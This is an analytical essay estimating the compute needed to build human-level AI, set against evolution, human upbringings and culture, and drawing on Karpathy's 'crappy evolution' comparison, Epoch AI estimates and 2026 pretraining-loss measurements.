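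An engineer has to reproduce intelligence, which has a different cost from producing it the first time. The writing already exists and the engineer can use it, just as a student can learn calculus in a year without repeating the centuries of mathematics that led to it. The objection therefore explains why the cost of building human-level intelligence on Earth now is low, rather than showing that it is high.

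"Copy" is also a misleading word for what happens in training. Pretraining, the first stage, in which a language model learns to predict text, copies only some of the results of evolution's design, whereas brain emulation would copy the design itself. The text contains what people wrote, but not the design of the brain that wrote it, and no book describes how a brain learns in enough detail for someone to build one. Researchers had to find a suitable network and a way to train it, and gradient descent then had to find weights that produce similar text.

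Andrej Karpathy gave the podcaster Patel an example of how much this inheritance saves, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. In OpenAI's early years, he worked there on an agent that was supposed to learn to use web pages with a keyboard and mouse by seeking rewards. It hit keys and clicked more or less at random, so it almost never earned a reward to learn from. Developers can now train such agents by starting from a language model.

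A hypothetical example shows why the starting point matters so much. Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each with ten options, only one of them right. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in 10^20 attempts. A language model that already picks the right option 80 percent of the time succeeds with probability 0.8^20, or about once in 87 attempts, and reinforcement learning can then improve on those successes. In this example, what the model learned from human text reduces the average number of attempts needed for a success by a factor of about 10^18.

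Some AI systems have learned without human data, including AlphaZero, which became superhuman at chess by playing against itself. But chess has exact rules and a clear result, so a program can practise this way indefinitely. Nobody has found a similar game that would teach general intelligence.

The objection also can't explain everything the latest models do. A proof of an open problem isn't in the training data, since nobody had written it before. The methods used in the proof may be, and a critic can fairly say that the model learned mathematics from human mathematicians, but every human mathematician did too.

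### Karpathy's "crappy evolution"

Karpathy calls pretraining "crappy evolution". Evolution builds skills into animals, so a newborn zebra, in his example, can run after its mother within minutes of birth. Engineers don't know how to rerun evolution, but they can train a system to imitate documents from the internet, which also builds a lot into it. Reinforcement learning becomes practical only after that. Karpathy says the result is more like a ghost than an animal, because it is a digital imitation of people.

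Karpathy was partly answering Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, whose position he and Patel discussed. As Patel presents it, an animal enters the world with no labels and no language, and has to make sense of everything from experience. Sutton would like AI to learn that way too, without what Patel describes as millions of years of training. Karpathy thinks it would be wonderful if one algorithm could learn everything from scratch, but he isn't sure such an algorithm exists. He also denies that animals are an example, because evolution's outer search produced them.

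If Sutton's approach worked, training might take about as much computation as a person's brain does while growing up, and it would require no human writing. That would be the best reply to the inheritance objection. But someone would first have to find the learner, and the zebra example suggests that evolution didn't produce one that starts with almost nothing. Karpathy's approach avoids that search but requires a much larger training run.

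Patel objected to the comparison between pretraining and evolution. A genome is far too small to list the connections in a brain, so he thinks evolution provides an algorithm for acquiring knowledge, while pretraining provides the knowledge itself. He suggested to Karpathy that the comparison might still hold if pretraining also teaches a model how to learn.

Karpathy largely accepted this. He thinks that during pretraining a model picks up facts and, separately, develops internal circuits for recognising and continuing patterns, which let it learn from examples in its input. He thinks the facts may even do harm, because models rely on them too much when a problem is unlike anything on the internet. When he was writing an unusual program, the models kept assuming it was conventional. He would like researchers to remove most of the knowledge and keep what he calls the "cognitive core".

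Patel's contrast is probably too sharp, since Shuvaev and colleagues compressed nearly finished skills into very small artificial genomes. But the disagreement matters because, if most of a training run goes into memorising facts, human-level intelligence might need much less compute than today's models. A small core would certainly take less compute to run. It might not take less to create, because so far developers know how to obtain those circuits only by training on an enormous amount of text, facts included.

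### The full bill

Comparing evolution with the final training run alone leaves out the engineers' own search and the culture they drew on.

We assume the final training run takes 10^27 FLOP. Final runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing, so the total, including experiments, failed runs and other research, is about 10^28 FLOP. Developers also learn from each other, so to avoid underestimating the total, we can count the computing used by all of them.

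By Epoch AI's estimate, OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100 chips at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts that at 10 to 15 percent of the world's supply, which was therefore equivalent to between 12 and 17 million chips. At 40 percent of an H100's full speed, 17 million of them do

1.7 × 10^7 chips × 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds = 4 × 10^29 FLOP

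in a year. The supply was much smaller in earlier years and has grown since, so 10^30 FLOP is a reasonable round figure for everything that AI chips have ever done, including answering users' questions.

Then there are the researchers. Suppose 100,000 people contributed, and count every second of 32 years of each one's life, asleep or awake:

10^5 people × 10^15 FLOP/s × 10^9 seconds = 10^29 FLOP.

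Finally, the models depend on human culture. Most people who ever lived wrote nothing that survives, but suppose we charge the whole human past to the bill. About 100 billion people have been born. At one full upbringing each, that is

10^11 people × 10^24 FLOP = 10^35 FLOP.

| Item | FLOP | Evolution's total is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| One final training run | 10^27 | 10^14 |
| One developer's research | 10^28 | 10^13 |
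| All AI chips so far | 10^30 | 10^11 |
| Brains of 100,000 researchers | 10^29 | 10^12 |
| Every human upbringing | 10^35 | 10^6 |

Culture makes up almost all of the total, but even with culture included, the total is a millionth of the evolution anchor. Current models fall short of human level, but if closing the gap took a thousand times as much computation as AI chips have done so far, the total would still be about 10^35 FLOP.

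The allowance for culture is very generous, because many people died in infancy and the brains of the rest worked mostly on seeing, moving and staying alive. But the brain may do more than 10^15 FLOP/s. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's range, the culture row rises to 10^37 FLOP, which is still one ten-thousandth of evolution's total.

The comparison might assign people several times more computation per synapse than worms, which would, if anything, overstate the human share. Cotra's estimate for a worm is 10^4 FLOP/s, or about 1.3 FLOP/s for each of its 7,500 synapses. Carlsmith's central estimate for a person is 10^15 FLOP/s, or between 1 and 10 FLOP/s for each of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses.

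The total of 10^35 FLOP leaves out the evolution of the people whose work it counts. An estimate of the compute needed to create intelligence the first time, without evolved minds to help, would have to add 10^41 FLOP, a million times the rest of the total. Nobody will have to repeat that computation. But even with evolution's work already done, a company might not be able to recreate human culture by running 10^35 FLOP on chips, because nobody knows how to make chips do the same work as human brains in the same number of operations.

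### What a child hears and what a model reads

A human upbringing is remarkable for how little language it needs. Training compute depends directly on the amount of text. For each token, training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, go into making the prediction, and about four go into calculating the gradient. Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters in its largest version, and Patel gives its family's training data as 15 trillion tokens. That makes

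6 × 4.05 × 10^11 parameters × 1.5 × 10^13 tokens = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP,

close to the 3.8 × 10^25 in Epoch AI's table.

Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 11 trillion words at three-quarters of a word per token. Someone who listened to speech at 200 words a minute for ten hours a day would hear about 900 million words in 20 years, and most children hear far fewer. BabyLM, a competition to train language models on a child-sized amount of text, sets its limit at 100 million words. Llama 3's training text was over 12,000 times what that listener would hear and 110,000 times the BabyLM limit.

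Part of this gap comes from a business decision. For any amount of training compute, some combination of model size and data gives the best predictions. Developers train smaller models on more text than this, because smaller models cost less to run for millions of users. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, say that leading models use up to 100 times as much data as the best combination would. But even GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019, trained on about 9 billion tokens, which is seven or eight times as many words as the listener heard.

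The gap in computation is much smaller than the gap in words, so the thousandfold differences in reading matter less if we count only FLOP. A brain does about 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 20 years, and Llama used only about 60 times as much. A person learns from fewer words but does roughly 200 times as much computation for each one. Much of that computation goes into sight, movement and other brain functions, and some of it helps the person connect words with things. The person also starts with whatever evolution built in.

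They matter more if the text runs out. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* projects that the largest model of 2028 will need 4.5 times as much data as it will have. Repeated training on the best material only partly solves this. Patel and Han cite evidence that dozens of passes over a carefully filtered collection work less well than using a larger collection of lower average quality. Synthetic data, written by models, may help, though Patel and Han didn't test how much. If it doesn't, developers will need a system that learns more like a child, and finding one would add to the outer search.

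### Learning on the job

People also keep learning after their education ends. In the interview with Patel, Karpathy named this as one of the main things models lacked. The strongest model he used at the time was GPT-5 Pro. A model can learn a good deal within one conversation, but the next one starts from the same weights as before.

According to Patel, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 have room for only about 0.07 bits per token of training data. While processing a conversation, the model stores about 320 kilobytes per token in temporary memory, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy compares the weights to a hazy memory of something you read a year ago, and the temporary memory to what you have in mind now.

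He suggested that people move the day's experience from one to the other during sleep. Language models had no equivalent stage for reviewing what had happened and keeping the useful parts. Patel said such a stage might emerge if developers rewarded models for remembering things across many sessions, as learning within a conversation had emerged from pretraining, but Karpathy wasn't persuaded.

Another option is to never end the conversation and keep all of it in memory. If a worker takes in 40,000 tokens a day, three years of experience come to about 44 million tokens. At 320 kilobytes per token, storing them would take 14 terabytes. Designs that use less memory per token can reduce this, so memory alone might be enough. If it is, learning on the job will mainly add to the running cost. If learning on the job requires a new kind of learner, finding one will add to the cost of the search.

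### How fast the cost is falling

Developers spend more every year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. But developers are buying better models with that money, and the cost of any fixed level of ability is falling fast.

The price of running a model is the easiest cost to observe. Epoch AI finds that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites similar estimates of 10 to 1,000 a year. It also cites a study that found the price fell by a factor of only 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems and 3.23 on another. Prices can fall because of competition and cheaper chips as well as better models, so they are an imperfect measure of how much computation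 is needed.

Training compute bears more directly on the question. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* concludes that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of ability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. It also cautions that different assumptions could change some estimates by nearly tenfold. If the requirement fell threefold every year, then in less than six years, training a model as good as Grok 4 would take no more compute than one human upbringing, 10^24 FLOP. If it fell tenfold every year, that would happen in less than three years. Nobody knows whether either rate can last that long.

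Patel and Han ran a small experiment to find the source of these gains. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took the best publicly known way of building a language model and a public collection of training text. They trained models with different combinations of the two and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. At 10^19 FLOP, better text had reduced the computation needed for the same score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7.

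Together that is a factor of 44, or about 1.9 a year, which is slower than Epoch AI's estimates. Patel and Han point out that many improvements in design don't show up in such small models, because those improvements are meant to make very large training runs possible. Better text may also matter less to a large model, which has enough capacity to absorb a lot of poor text. Still, the result bears on the inheritance objection, because most of the saving in this experiment came from choosing human writing more carefully. The 2019 collection consisted of web pages that Reddit users had liked. By 2025, researchers were training programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

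In November 2026 OpenAI published a more direct record of its progress. Its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of the intelligence in modern AI comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a very large body of data. The usual measure of a predictor is its loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and look up the probability p it assigned to "chocolate". We do the same for every token in a text, and average the negative logarithms:

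L = −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ.

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0.

OpenAI measured the loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct token rises by about 2 percent a year at the earlier rate and about 17 percent a year at the later one.

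Some readers doubt that the jump marks a lasting change of pace. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then solved the problem, so two years of ordinary research produced gains all at once, starting with Spud in March 2026. The dates fit, and gw thinks METR should have included this explanation. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports a suggestion by the philosopher Toby Ord that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that the sample of code was small and that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens partway through.

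Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. GPT-5.2 predicted text only slightly better than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier, though it was far more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capabilities. Much of that difference came from reinforcement learning. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's loss curve in reply to OpenAI's and expressed the same reservation about loss (Kaplan, 2026).

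The chart's main drawback for estimating compute requirements is that it plots loss against date. Raschka would like to see the same points plotted against training FLOP. The newer models may predict better because OpenAI found more efficient methods, or only because it had the compute for much larger training runs. Its computing capacity roughly quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025.
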